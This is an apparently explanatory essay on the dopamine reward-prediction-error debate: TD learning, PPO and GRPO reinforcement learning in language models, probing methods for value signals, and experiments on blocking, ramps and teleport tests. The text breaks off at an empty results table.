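# Lessons from the dopamine prediction-error dispute for finding value signals in trained models

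## What do value, prediction error and goal mean, and how are they looked for?

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it predicted. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning, and in the 1980s computer scientists built it into a family of learning algorithms. Neuroscientists later found that the firing of many dopamine cells in the midbrain closely resembles the error term in one of these algorithms. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the history of this finding. Researchers now look for similar quantities inside large language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, and some report finding them.

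Reward, value and prediction error have everyday meanings, but each also has an exact definition in the theory of learning. Most of the arguments about dopamine and about trained models depend on distinguishing these three terms from one another.

### Reward, value and the TD error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each moment the learner is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard or the second after a light flashes. It acts, reaches another state, and may receive a reward, an outcome that counts as good in the task, such as juice for a thirsty monkey or a mark of 1 for a correct answer.

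Rewards are often rare. The tutorial chapter *Value Learning through Reinforcement* (Daw and Tobler, 2014) uses American football as an example. Most plays score no points, but a play that carries the ball close to the end zone improves the team's prospects, so a coach who judged each play only by the points scored on it would make bad decisions. The coach needs to estimate value, which is the total future reward expected from the present situation. Value depends on the learner's policy, or how it will behave from then on, so a winning chess position is worth less to a poor player than to a good one.

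A learner usually values later reward less. It multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, once for every step of waiting. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. If γ is 1, the reward is worth 1 however far away it is.

Adding up a long and uncertain future looks laborious, but there is a shortcut. The value of the present state is the next reward plus everything after it, and "everything after it" is just the value of the next state, discounted by one step. If a learner's estimates are right, the two sides of that equation agree on average. Where they disagree, the mismatch is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

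δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward received on the step and V is the learner's current estimate of value. The learner updates V(present state) by adding δ multiplied by a learning rate, which moves it a fraction of the way towards the better estimate.

The formula includes the reward, r, but the error can be large even when no reward arrives. Daw and Tobler give the example of a waiter who clears away a glass with a few sips of wine left. Nothing unpleasant has happened to the diner, so r is zero, but the expected future has become slightly worse, so the error is negative. At the end of a task, the next state is worth zero because nothing more is to come, so the TD error is just the reward received minus the reward predicted.

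### A worked example

Suppose that in every trial a light (the cue) comes on and a reward of 1 follows after a fixed delay. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and all values start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the period before it stays at zero.

On the first trial, there is no error until the reward arrives. The reward is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner raises the value of the delay by half of that, to 0.5. The cue stays at 0 because the delay was still worth 0 when it followed the cue. On the second trial, the learner moves from a cue worth 0 to a delay worth 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5 and raises the cue to 0.25. The reward is now half expected, so its error is only 0.5, and the delay rises to 0.75. After a third trial, the delay is worth 0.875 and the cue 0.5.

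| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward arrives | Value of cue after the trial | Value of delay after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The error starts at the reward, moves to the beginning of the delay and ends at the cue. It stays there because nothing earlier predicts the cue. As Daw and Tobler point out, the step from a state worth zero to the cue, with no reward on the way, gives an error equal to the value of the cue. This makes it hard to tell whether a signal recorded at that moment represents value or error. If the experimenter withholds the reward after the third trial, the error at the usual time of the reward is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875,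 a sharp dip.

The error's gradual movement depends on the learning rule. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the trial ends, then adjusts every state towards the total reward that followed it. In this example it would raise the values of the cue and the delay together, to 0.5 after one trial and 0.875 after three, and no error would travel back through the delay. The movement also depends on the state representation, which is how the learner divides its situation and the passage of time into units. The example treats the whole delay as one state, but the formula also allows the delay to be split into ten states, in which case the error would have ten steps to cross.

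Value and error also differ under discounting. In a ten-step wait for a reward with γ at 0.9, once learning is complete, value rises from 0.39 on the first step to 1 on the last because the reward is getting closer. The TD error is zero on all ten steps because the learner fully expects the rise.

### How language models learn from reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its prediction errors at this stage concern words, not reward. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual framing, in which each token the model writes is an action and the text so far is the state. The reward often comes only once, at the end. When DeepSeek trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a mathematical answer earned an accuracy reward of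 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The training program then has to determine which tokens to make more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one method for this, called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is a network, or part of one, whose explicit task is to estimate value. The program uses the critic's estimates to compute the TD error at each token, by the same formula as above, and adds up the errors from that token onwards, giving less weight to later ones. The sum is the token's advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

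Critics take a lot of memory and compute, and they are hard to train for language. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and that only the last token is scored, which gives the critic little to learn from at the others. Long reasoning makes training harder still, because a model may write something wrong and correct it a page later, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final score.

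Their alternative was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has no critic. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, which is applied to every token in it. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

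GRPO is closer to the Monte Carlo learner of the worked example than to TD learning. It also tends to be used with different settings from PPO. *Learning Without Critics* (2025), which studies both methods on classic test problems, opens with a comparison in which PPO discounts at 0.99 and GRPO does not discount. Without discounting, and with one reward at the end, correct value estimates rise on answers that are turning out well and fall on the others. These changes average to zero across all answers, so there is no overall upward drift as an answer gets longer.

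GRPO isn't clearly better than PPO, despite its popularity. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but came close once the researchers tuned it to rely less on the critic's intermediate estimates. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely gave up critics after *DeepSeek-R1*, and that interest in them has since revived. Across the paper's more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, while GRPO often matched or beat it when each update used many.

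For anyone who searches a finished model for value, the choice of method matters. A critic represents value because somebody trained it to. But the critic is often a separate network, which developers have no need to keep once training is over, and under GRPO there never was one. The group average in GRPO is a rough estimate of a question's value, but the training program calculates it outside the model. A model may still come to carry something like an estimate of value, since knowing how well an answer is going could help in writing the rest of it. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the training method does not answer it. (Some versions of PPO let the critic share layers with the model, and there the case for expecting value information in those layers is stronger.)

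Developers also normally freeze a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, before people use it. TD learning uses the prediction error to update the learner's estimates, but no error can change the weights of a frozen model. A signal that looks like a prediction error in a frozen model must therefore either have another function, such as influencing what the model writes later in the same conversation, or have no function.

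### Looking inside a trained model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes the next a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. Researchers can record the whole list repeatedly and for any text, which no one can do with a brain. In some of the work on value signals, a "neuron" is one number in this list, not a biological cell, and it doesn't necessarily represent any one thing.

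A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from hidden states. To look for expected reward, they might collect hidden states from the middle of many answers, note which answers turned out right, and fit a probe that predicts the result. If it succeeds on answers it was not fitted to, the hidden states contain information about the result.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need a target chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, usually called features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "French" or "errors in code". The label is a human interpretation and can be wrong even when the feature is real.

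Probes and autoencoders only read the hidden state, while other methods, such as ablation and steering, change it. In ablation, researchers set chosen parts of the network to zero and measure the effect on the output. If accuracy collapses on mathematics but not on history, those parts probably matter for mathematics. In steering, researchers add or subtract a chosen pattern in the hidden state while the model runs and look for a matching change in behaviour, such as more cautious answers.

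### Decodable, used, or computed as value

These tools support claims of different strength, and reports often don't keep them separate. The weakest claim is that a quantity can be decoded, meaning that a suitable probe can read it. A stronger claim is that the system uses the quantity, so its behaviour would change if the quantity changed. The strongest is that the system computes the quantity as value. This means that the quantity tracks expected future reward, whatever cue produces the expectation, and that the system uses it accordingly, for example to choose between two courses of action.

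In the ten-step wait, a neuron can pass both a probe and an ablation test without representing value. One neuron in a network that has learned the task might only count the steps since the cue. Value and the count both rise during the wait, so a probe can decode value from this neuron almost perfectly. Setting the neuron to zero makes the network prepare for the reward at the wrong time, which shows that the network uses the neuron but not what the neuron represents. Doubling the reward reveals that the neuron doesn't represent value, because the value at every step doubles while the count stays the same.

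In a language model, the counterpart of the clock might be the length of an answer, the difficulty of a question or the confident tone of a paragraph. All of these can correlate with future reward, but a model could also track them for purposes unrelated to reward. A critic can use such shortcuts too, but its training pushes it towards value itself and corrects it wherever a shortcut gives the wrong estimate.

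### Value, expected reward and goals

Suppose someone is walking to a bakery to buy a loaf of bread. The loaf is the reward. Her expectation of reward is the probability she gives to the shop still having one, say 80%. Value is the total reward she expects from then on, including the coffee she will probably drink afterwards, and later rewards may count for less. The street corner before the bakery therefore has a high value, even though she wants nothing on the corner itself.

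Getting the loaf is also her goal, meaning that her behaviour is organised to bring it about. If roadworks close the street, she takes another, and if she hears that the bakery has sold out, she tries the supermarket. Her neighbour may know her habits well enough to predict just as accurately that she will come home with bread, but he is not trying to get her a loaf. An accurate forecast of reward inside a person or a network is therefore not evidence of a goal. Tests for a goal have to change the outcome or the route to it and see whether the actions change too.

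Value and expected reward can be hard to separate in a language model. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end of an answer, and nothing is discounted, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that it will turn out right. Its expected reward is the same number, and so is a well-calibrated confidence estimate. A probe fitted on such answers can't distinguish the three. Telling them apart takes a task in which the rewards differ in size or arrive at different times.

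## Why did the prediction-error account of dopamine look settled?

Dopamine neurons are a small population of midbrain cells, most of them in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres branch widely and release dopamine in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps an animal learn and choose actions. By the 1990s there was good evidence that these cells were involved in reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, rats will press a bar to send current through the dopamine pathways, and drugs that block dopamine receptors slow an animal's learning to press for food. But researchers had to record from single neurons in awake animals to find out what the cells signal from moment to moment.

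### The 1997 paper

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) combined more than a decade of recordings from dopamine neurons with the theory of temporal-difference (TD) learning. In the task they describe most fully, a monkey touched a lever after a small light came on, then received a drop of fruit juice.

Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. By then the burst followed the light, and the neurons no longer responded to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between had marked the time.

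All of these responses match the TD error in the earlier worked example. Simpler accounts fit less well. A cell that simply responded to juice would have kept responding after training, and a cell that represented value would have fired throughout the wait, because value stays high until the juice arrives.

Each response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The neurons responded similarly to apple and juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not cause the burst. New objects did, but usually for only a few presentations.

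Schultz's laboratory also moved the juice by half a second, in work it later published as *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998). Neurons that had stopped responding to the juice burst again when it came early or late. They also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early. The simplest TD model wrongly predicts a dip in the early case too, because it treats every moment after the light as a separate state, so its old prediction for the usual time stays in place even after the juice has come.

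The 1997 paper used that simplest model. Schultz and colleagues gave their simulated learner a separate adjustable weight for each time step after the light. They needed something like this because a single weight for the light couldn't predict when the juice would come. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a stimulus over time.

### Blocking

The juice task doesn't show whether a dopamine neuron comes to respond to a cue because the cue was paired with reward or because the reward was surprising. Blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s, distinguishes these explanations. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the light and a sound are then presented together before the food, the rat learns little or nothing about the sound. The sound was paired with food many times, but the food was never a surprise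 because the light already predicted it.

In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) ran this experiment on monkeys, with pictures as the cues.

| Stage | Blocked picture (X) | Control picture (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A, then juice | B, no juice |
| Compound training | A and X together, then juice | B and Y together, then juice |
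| Test | X alone | Y alone |

X and Y preceded juice equally often, but A already led the monkeys to expect juice when X appeared, while the juice after Y was a surprise. In the test, the monkeys licked the juice spout for a median of 323 milliseconds in the two seconds after Y appeared, compared with 0 after X. They had looked at all four pictures, so they had not missed X.

The neurons followed the same pattern. Of 85 tested, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 to neither, and none only to X. When no juice followed the picture, 30 neurons reduced their firing after Y and one did after X. Most of the 16 that responded to both had also responded to picture B before it was followed by juice. Waelti and colleagues suggest that these neurons were generalising from pictures that predicted juice.

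The blocking result is strong evidence that surprise governs what dopamine neurons learn to respond to. It is weaker evidence for TD learning in particular, because the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 also predicts blocking, and that model calculates only one error per trial and does not represent time within the trial.

### The size of the error

The size of an error signal should also match the size of the error. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) tested this with a task in which the reward kept changing. A target lit up, and a monkey could look at it at any point in a four-second trial. The monkey earned fluid only if it looked within a hidden time window, from 0.2 ml at the start of the window to 0.28 ml at the end. The window moved about every hundred trials, so the monkeys had to find it again.

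Suppose a monkey's prediction moves a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. The prediction is then a weighted average of past rewards, with weights of α for the latest, α(1 − α) for the one before it, α(1 − α)² for the one before that, and so on. If α is 0.5, the first three weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A neuron that signals the prediction error should fire more when the current reward is large and less when recent rewards were large, and older rewards should affect its firing less.

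Across 50 dopamine neurons, Bayer and Glimcher found that the firing rate varied with the size of the prediction error only when the reward was better than expected. These neurons fire only about five times a second at rest, which leaves little room for a decrease, and they suggested that another system might carry the negative errors. Hart and colleagues (2014) later measured dopamine release in rats and found a signal that covered both positive and negative errors.

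The monkeys in this experiment had practised for a long time and settled on a fixed strategy. The error could still be decoded from the neurons' firing, but it was only weakly related to what the monkeys did next, so they hardly seemed to use it in this task.

### Were they dopamine neurons?

Until about 2010, researchers usually had to identify dopamine neurons by indirect signs, such as slow firing and broad electrical impulses. Bayer and Glimcher also required each neuron to fire a burst after an unexpected fluid reward. This criterion guaranteed a sample of cells that respond to unexpected reward, even if dopamine neurons in general do not, but it can't explain why the response depended so regularly on past rewards.

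In *Neuron-type-specific signals for reward and punishment in the ventral tegmental area*, Cohen, Haesler and colleagues (2012) solved the problem of identifying dopamine neurons in mice by giving a light-sensitive protein to those neurons only. Any cell that fired promptly when an optical fibre delivered a flash of light had to be a dopamine neuron. The mice learned that different odours predicted different outcomes, some pleasant and some not. Every dopamine neuron identified by light showed brief responses of the kind expected of a prediction error. Other cells in the same area, which release the inhibitory transmitter GABA, stayed active between odour and outcome at a level that depended on the expected reward. Their activity looked more like a value signal, which dopamine neurons could use as one input for calculating an error.

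However, light-tagged cells don't always match the textbook picture. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* includes recordings from 28 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, 15 of them tagged as dopamine neurons, and most of the dopamine cells still responded to rewards that the mice expected. A TD account can accommodate this, since an animal that can't time a delay exactly is always slightly surprised by the reward. But in many cells the response to an expected reward only approaches zero, whereas in the 1997 figure it disappears completely.

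### What made the case persuasive

TD learning was developed before it was applied to dopamine, and by 1992 a computer had learned to play backgammon using it. Nobody had designed the formula to fit dopamine neurons, so its fit was much more impressive than if it had been written to describe the recordings. Acceptance was still slow, and Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected an early paper on the idea seven times before it appeared in 1996.

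The match was also visible without statistics. Dudhabhate and Costa compare its impact with the discovery of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. And the theory was useful to psychiatrists, who could now describe addiction and schizophrenia, both already linked to dopamine, as possible faults in calculating prediction errors.

Researchers then replicated the finding. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a 2017 review, cites two dozen papers for it in monkeys alone. Other groups found similar signals in rodents and humans, using methods from electrodes to fluorescent sensors. Experiments that switched dopamine neurons on or off during learning added causal evidence. By 2015, Schultz's *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* could describe dopamine neurons as sending "a global reward signal" to the striatum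 and frontal cortex.

### What the experiments had not tested

In most of these experiments, an animal sat still, a cue came on, and a reward followed after a short delay. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine signals mostly conform to a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve, and the discrepancies appear in tasks that go beyond it. Repeating a simple task in another species therefore does little to expose the model's weaknesses. In the juice task, the light predicts reward, prompts a movement and signals what will happen next, and a dopamine response to any of these would appear at the same moment.

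The animals' training also helped the account look settled. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a feature on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, quotes Joshua Dudman of the Janelia Research Campus as saying that most tests use animals that have almost finished learning, because the results are more robust. But the theory is about learning, and Dudman and Luke Coddington, who followed mice from the start, propose instead that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. Coddington points out that animals that know the task well still show considerable responses to reward.

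Averages also hid variation between neurons. In the rat recordings reported in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), the average response to a change in reward matched the theory for both positive and negative errors. Of the 44 neurons, all known to respond to reward, 13 showed a significant positive error and 7 a significant negative one. The test compared only the first five and last five trials of each block, so it will have missed some weak effects, but these counts are still far from what a uniform signal would produce.

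Schultz and colleagues had already warned in 1997 that the brain can't tell from a single number which kind of reward has arrived, so an animal guided by that number alone might learn to approach food when thirsty. They also listed unpleasant events and attention as open issues.

### Neurons that respond to other things

Engelhard and colleagues (2019) gave mice a more demanding task. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which towers appeared briefly on the left and right, and earned water by turning towards the side where more towers had appeared. The researchers used a microscope to record the activity of 303 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. As the mice ran down the maze, different neurons responded to different things, including towers on one side, the mouse's position and its movements, but most responded in much the same way when the water came.

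Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton University, expected the standard model to explain these data and advised Engelhard to fit it, but it didn't fit. Daw told The Transmitter that the experience was a wake-up call, especially after he watched videos of what the mice saw in the maze.

Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Daw and Engelhard, then proposed a repair. In many TD models, value is a sum over features of the situation:

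V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ measures one feature, such as the number of towers so far on the left, and each w is the learned weight of that feature in predicting reward. The standard model adds everything up before it calculates the error. In the repaired version, each dopamine neuron receives only some of the features. In the simplest case it receives one, and its error is

δᵢ = r/n + wᵢ(γφᵢ(next state) − φᵢ(present state))

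These errors sum to exactly the old TD error. Suppose a tower appears on the left and raises the left-tower feature's share of value from 0.3 to 0.4, with no discounting and no reward yet. The neuron for that feature has an error of 0.1 and the others have none, so the total is 0.1. Anyone who recorded only the first neuron would probably think it was a visual cell. When water arrives, every neuron receives the same share of the reward, r/n, which explains why they respond alike to reward.

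The model predicts that a neuron's response to a tower depends on which side is ahead, which would not be true of a purely visual cell. A tower on the leading side makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly, so it should raise expected reward, and a tower on the other side should lower it. Lee and colleagues went back to the mouse recordings and found that neurons sensitive to towers responded much more strongly to those on the leading side. This is good evidence that the responses are not purely visual, though greater attention to the leading side could produce a similar difference.

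The repair applies the claim to the population of neurons instead of to each neuron. It also explains why methods that average over many cells kept finding the classic signal. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify the features in advance, so a modeller can explain almost any odd response by supposing a feature to match. Dudman objects in The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

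Some dopamine neurons also differ too much from the others for this repair to work. Cells that project to different parts of the brain differ in their genes and activity. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that the classic pattern is clearest in the mesolimbic pathway, which runs from the ventral tegmental area to the lower striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. In the tail of the striatum, researchers have found dopamine signals that respond to threats and not to reward.

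### Errors about actions and neutral cues

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also seems to signal an error that has no reward term. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to move left or right according to a sound. Dopamine in this region rose with the movement, and the rise fitted an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes (counted as 1) and its existing tendency to take it. If a mouse goes left after a sound when its tendency to do so was 0.2, the error is 0.8, and it falls to 0.1 once the tendency reaches 0.9.

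Learning from the action prediction error strengthens whatever the animal already does, so it builds habits but cannot by itself discover which action is rewarded. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that the animal uses the reward prediction error to learn the right action and the action prediction error to make that action habitual. Both errors shrink as a mouse masters the task, because the rewarded action is also the one it repeats. A dopamine response that fades with practice therefore doesn't show which error the neurons carry. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the reward while keeping the action the same.

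A more direct challenge comes from the nucleus accumbens, where the classic signal is strongest. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral sounds, A then B or C then D, with no food. A sensor in the brain glowed in proportion to the dopamine released. If dopamine tracked only errors about reward, the sounds should not have changed the glow.

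In the first group of 14 rats, all four sounds triggered dopamine release at first, and the responses declined with repetition, as responses to novelty do. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound, fell faster and further than those to A and C. The researchers then reversed the order in five more rats, so that B and D came first. The response to B and D returned immediately, although the rats had heard them many times by then, so the novelty of the sounds can't explain it. In another six rats, the researchers swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the response rose again. This suggests that the rats had predicted which sound would follow, not just that one would. When B later preceded food in the first group, the same recording sites showed the usual reward prediction error.

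The swap result is the least secure of these. The extra dopamine built up slowly, the researchers measured it in a window that suited this, and the effect was only just significant. The main result is firmer because it appeared in all three groups and with two sensors.

Defenders of a value-only account could reply that rats value information, or that these rats had come to associate sounds in general with food. Costa and colleagues answer that animals don't work for sounds trained this way, and that responses to A and C should have grown with training if the sounds had acted like rewards. The feature-specific model doesn't help this account either, because each of its neurons still predicts reward. When there is no reward to predict, the weights and errors stay at zero.

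One of their findings is hard to explain simply. After B had been paired with food, rats with normal brain function searched for food more when they heard A than when they heard C, so they had worked out that A led to B and B to food. Yet A and C triggered similar dopamine release. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) had found in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* that the firing of dopamine neurons reflected such inferred value. The amount of dopamine released may not always match the neurons' firing, or the sensor may have missed a small difference in release.

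### Where opinion stands in 2026

Dudhabhate and Costa, writing in May 2026, call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they think the field is probably between paradigms, and that researchers will either improve the TD account substantially or abandon it. They think the account can explain many of the anomalies. For instance, dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, which a model with several parallel value functions can allow for. Learning that involves no reward is much harder to explain. Costa also led the experiments with neutral sounds, so this is a participant's judgement, and not everyone shares it.

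The June 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* discusses experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues. It concludes that mesolimbic dopamine does follow the TD rule, provided that the model includes the animal's beliefs about what is happening in the task. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory in which dopamine neurons converted patterned input from the striatum into something like a TD error, even in untrained mice. This partly answers the complaint about well-trained animals. But the experimenters supplied the input, so the result shows what the circuit can calculate, not what input it normally receives.

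The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* argues for new models that experiments could prove wrong. Samuel Gershman of Harvard University, who defends the prediction-error account, said in the site's earlier feature that he would drop the account at once if the evidence against it were strong enough, but that so far it isn't.

The broad 2015 claim that dopamine neurons send one global reward signal is now very hard to defend. A narrower claim has survived, which is that the activity of many mesolimbic dopamine neurons looks much like a reward prediction error when a simple cue predicts a reward. But researchers disagree about what even these neurons signal, because their activity can ramp up as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, and because a rival model, ANCCR, explains the classic responses differently.

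## Does a rising dopamine signal report value or a prediction error?

The dopamine signals described so far were mostly brief bursts and dips, but dopamine can also climb for several seconds as an animal nears a reward, which researchers call a ramp. Ramps are a problem for the prediction-error account because an animal that knows a task well should expect each step towards the reward, and an expected step produces no error. Some researchers have concluded that ramps represent value, but others have found several ways a TD error could also rise gradually.

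### Uncertainty or averaged errors?

An early dispute of this kind concerned an experiment in which Fiorillo and colleagues (2003) showed macaques five pictures, each followed by juice with a different probability (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, and any juice came as the picture disappeared. After training, the burst of dopamine firing that followed a picture grew with the probability of juice, as TD learning predicts. But average firing also climbed during the two seconds, and climbed highest for the 50% picture. Juice is least certain at 50%, so Fiorillo and colleagues proposed that the climb represents uncertainty about the reward.

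Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, derived the same climb from prediction errors. They start from the low resting rate of dopamine neurons, which leaves little room for firing to fall. In Fiorillo's recordings, positive errors raised firing by about 270% and negative errors lowered it by only about 55%.

This asymmetry matters as soon as someone averages over trials. With the 50% picture, a trained monkey predicts 0.5, so juice gives an error of +0.5 and no juice gives −0.5. The true errors average to zero. If negative errors appear in the firing at only a sixth of their size, which is the figure Niv and colleagues used, the average is (0.5 − 0.083)/2, or about 0.21. For a picture with probability p, and with negative errors scaled by a factor d, the average is

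p(1 − p)(1 − d)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, which is largest when p is 0.5. Average firing at the time of the juice therefore increases with uncertainty, even though the neurons signal only prediction errors.

Over the following trials, learning moves the error from each outcome back towards the picture, as in the earlier worked example, and the error shrinks as it goes. These errors are positive about as often as they are negative, but the negative ones barely change the firing rate, so the average is above zero and rises towards the juice. On this account, the ramp comes from averaging across trials and does not occur in any single trial.

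If a researcher recorded many neurons in one trial, uncertainty should therefore produce a smooth climb, while leftover errors should produce scattered rises and falls. Niv and colleagues also pointed to experiments with a gap between the end of the picture and the juice. The ramp was small or absent in these experiments, even though the monkey has to time the gap itself and so should be at least as uncertain. The average response at the time of the juice remained. In the TD simulations, a lower learning rate flattens the ramp without lowering its final peak. This would fit the results if monkeys learn more slowly across a gap, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

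### Ramps in single trials

*Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) describes an experiment, reported by Howe and colleagues in 2013, that measured dopamine in the striatum while rats ran through mazes to a distant reward. Dopamine rose from the start of a run to the goal. Averaging can't explain this ramp, because it was visible in single runs. In the examples where a rat paused on the way, dopamine closely matched its distance from the goal. The peak was about the same on quick and slow runs, and in short and long mazes, but it was higher when the reward was larger. A value signal should do all of this if value depends on how near the goal is.

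Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, argued in more detail that a rising dopamine signal represents value. They trained rats to poke their noses into a lit port, wait for a burst of noise and choose a port on the left or right. Each of these ports delivered a sugar pellet with its own probability, which changed occasionally without warning. Rats that had recently earned more pellets were quicker to start the next trial.

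A fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens showed dopamine ramping up within a trial when rats expected a reward. The researchers used a reinforcement-learning model to estimate value and prediction error at each moment. In every recording session, dopamine correlated more strongly with value than with prediction error. The same laboratory had previously measured dopamine electrically, using voltammetry, and found that it closely matched value.

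Mohebi and colleagues also recorded from 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which they had used flashes of light to identify as dopamine neurons. These neurons fired bursts after cues, and the burst after the click that announced a pellet was larger when pellets had been scarce, as a prediction error should be. But their firing did not increase as the rats approached the ports, although the sensor showed dopamine rising then. Their resting rate also did not change between periods of high and low reward. Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts from the cell bodies support learning, while separate mechanisms inside the nucleus accumbens release additional dopamine that represents value and motivates the animal to work.

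They also argued against reading the ramp as an error. After a few rewards in a row, the ramps grew stronger while the responses to the pellet click grew weaker. It is hard to see how a slow learner could change its errors along the whole approach so quickly. The stronger ramps alone are less of a problem for the error reading, because when value is higher everywhere, the differences from moment to moment are larger too.

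### Why a ramp fits both readings

Suppose five positions along a track have values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With no discounting, and no reward until the end, the TD error at each step is the change in value. The changes are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the error ramps up as value does. If the values were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, every change would be 1 and the error would be flat. The error ramps up when the value curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper towards the goal.

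Gershman (2014), in *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors*, used this argument to defend the prediction-error account. If an animal's estimate of value grows with the square of its nearness to the goal, the values might be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 as it approaches. The changes are then 3, 5, 7 and 9, which form a straight upward ramp roughly like those researchers had recorded.

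Discounting makes the condition stricter. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give no error, because half of each value equals the one before it. The error ramps only if value rises more steeply than discounting alone would make it.

Researchers can't observe the value curve directly, so they use a model to estimate it from an animal's behaviour. If they assume the wrong shape for the curve, the prediction error they calculate from it will also be wrong. The correlations with value that Mohebi and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

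### The teleport experiment

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, looked for situations where value and its rate of change would behave differently whatever the exact shape of the value curve. They placed mice on a wheel, with their heads held still, in front of a virtual track with patterned walls. The scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the mouse ran, and the mouse received a drop of water near the end. They used an optical fibre and a fluorescent calcium indicator to record the activity of dopamine nerve fibres in the ventral (lower) striatum. As the 16 mice learned the task, the signal developed a ramp lasting three to four seconds.

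The researchers then sometimes moved a mouse instantly to a place further along the track. In the numerical example, if a mouse jumps from the position worth 2 to the one worth 8 and pauses there, a value signal should rise to 8 and stay at 8. An error signal should be 6 at the jump and zero immediately afterwards. If the scene keeps moving, the error instead returns to its usual level on the ramp at the new position. A longer jump to the same place, from 1 to 8, should leave a value signal at 8 but produce a larger error of 7.

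Changing the scene's speed provides another test. If the scene moves twice as fast, value goes from 1 to 4 to 16 in two steps. It still ends at 16, but it rises by 3 and then 12 instead of by 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Change to the trial | Expected of a value signal | Expected of an error signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
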